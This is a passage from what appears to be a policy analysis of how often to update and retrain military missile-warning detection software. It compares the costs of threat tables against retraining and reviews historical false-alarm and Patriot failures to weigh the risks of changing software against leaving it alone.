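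| Share handled by the threat file (illustrative) | Threat file interval (months) | Retraining interval (months) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 18 |
| 30 per cent | 3.7 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| 70 per cent | 2.4 | 11 | 9.3 |

A threat file saves more than halving the cost of retraining would, even if the file handles only 30 per cent of the harm. It also lets engineers retrain the software less often, which leaves more time for a shadow run.

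Engineers could add a table row for a new missile within days or weeks and start retraining the software at the same time. The retrained version would go through a shadow run and then a trial on one type of sensor, while the other type kept its certified baseline. If an approved change plan already covered the missile, officials would not need to approve the retraining separately.

No public rule appears to allow this whole sequence for warning software. But Combat Forces Command already lets a pilot programme for space command-and-control software follow its own "Responsive Operational Acceptance Plan" instead of the normal fielding process. The command could presumably write a similar plan for detectors.

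The main drawback of combining methods is complexity. Two retrained networks with three threat tables each make six combinations to test, and different hardware could multiply that number, as with the F-35. The programme would need to retire old combinations quickly.

### Failures from changing software and from leaving it alone

| Failure | Role of changing or testing software | Role of failing to change it |
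|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 and March 1980 | Test data reached the live warning network | None clear |
| NORAD, June 1980 | None, because a chip failed | NORAD had no adequate check on outgoing messages |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | A new system met conditions its software couldn't handle | None clear |
| Dhahran, 1991 | An earlier update was probably incomplete | The fix arrived a day late |
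| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | None known | The software's information about harmless rockets was out of date |
| Tornado, 2003 | None known | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad |

The cases don't show that either changing software or leaving it alone is generally safer. In all the clear nuclear examples where a software change caused harm, the result was a false alarm that people caught. Failing to change software contributed to both fatal Patriot cases, but Patriot fired weapons and its crews had far less time to act.

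The public record is also biased toward false alarms. A false alarm wakes people up, launches aircraft and leads to investigations. If an outdated detector misses a foreign test launch that a radar later detects, the military has good reason to keep the weakness secret. The number of public cases therefore can't be used to estimate $K$ or $a$.

Repeating familiar tests for another six months would have increased the lag without revealing Patriot's clock fault or the Soviet satellites' problem with sunlight. A shorter programme that included a week-long run and tested a full range of sun angles might have reduced both the lag and the risk of each release.

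The incidents differ more in their remedies than in their causes. NORAD needed a separate test machine in 1979, and the Russian radar crews needed to receive Norway's launch notice in 1995. Faster detector updates would have helped little in either case. Even at Dhahran, a precise message to the crews could have replaced the software fix that arrived late.
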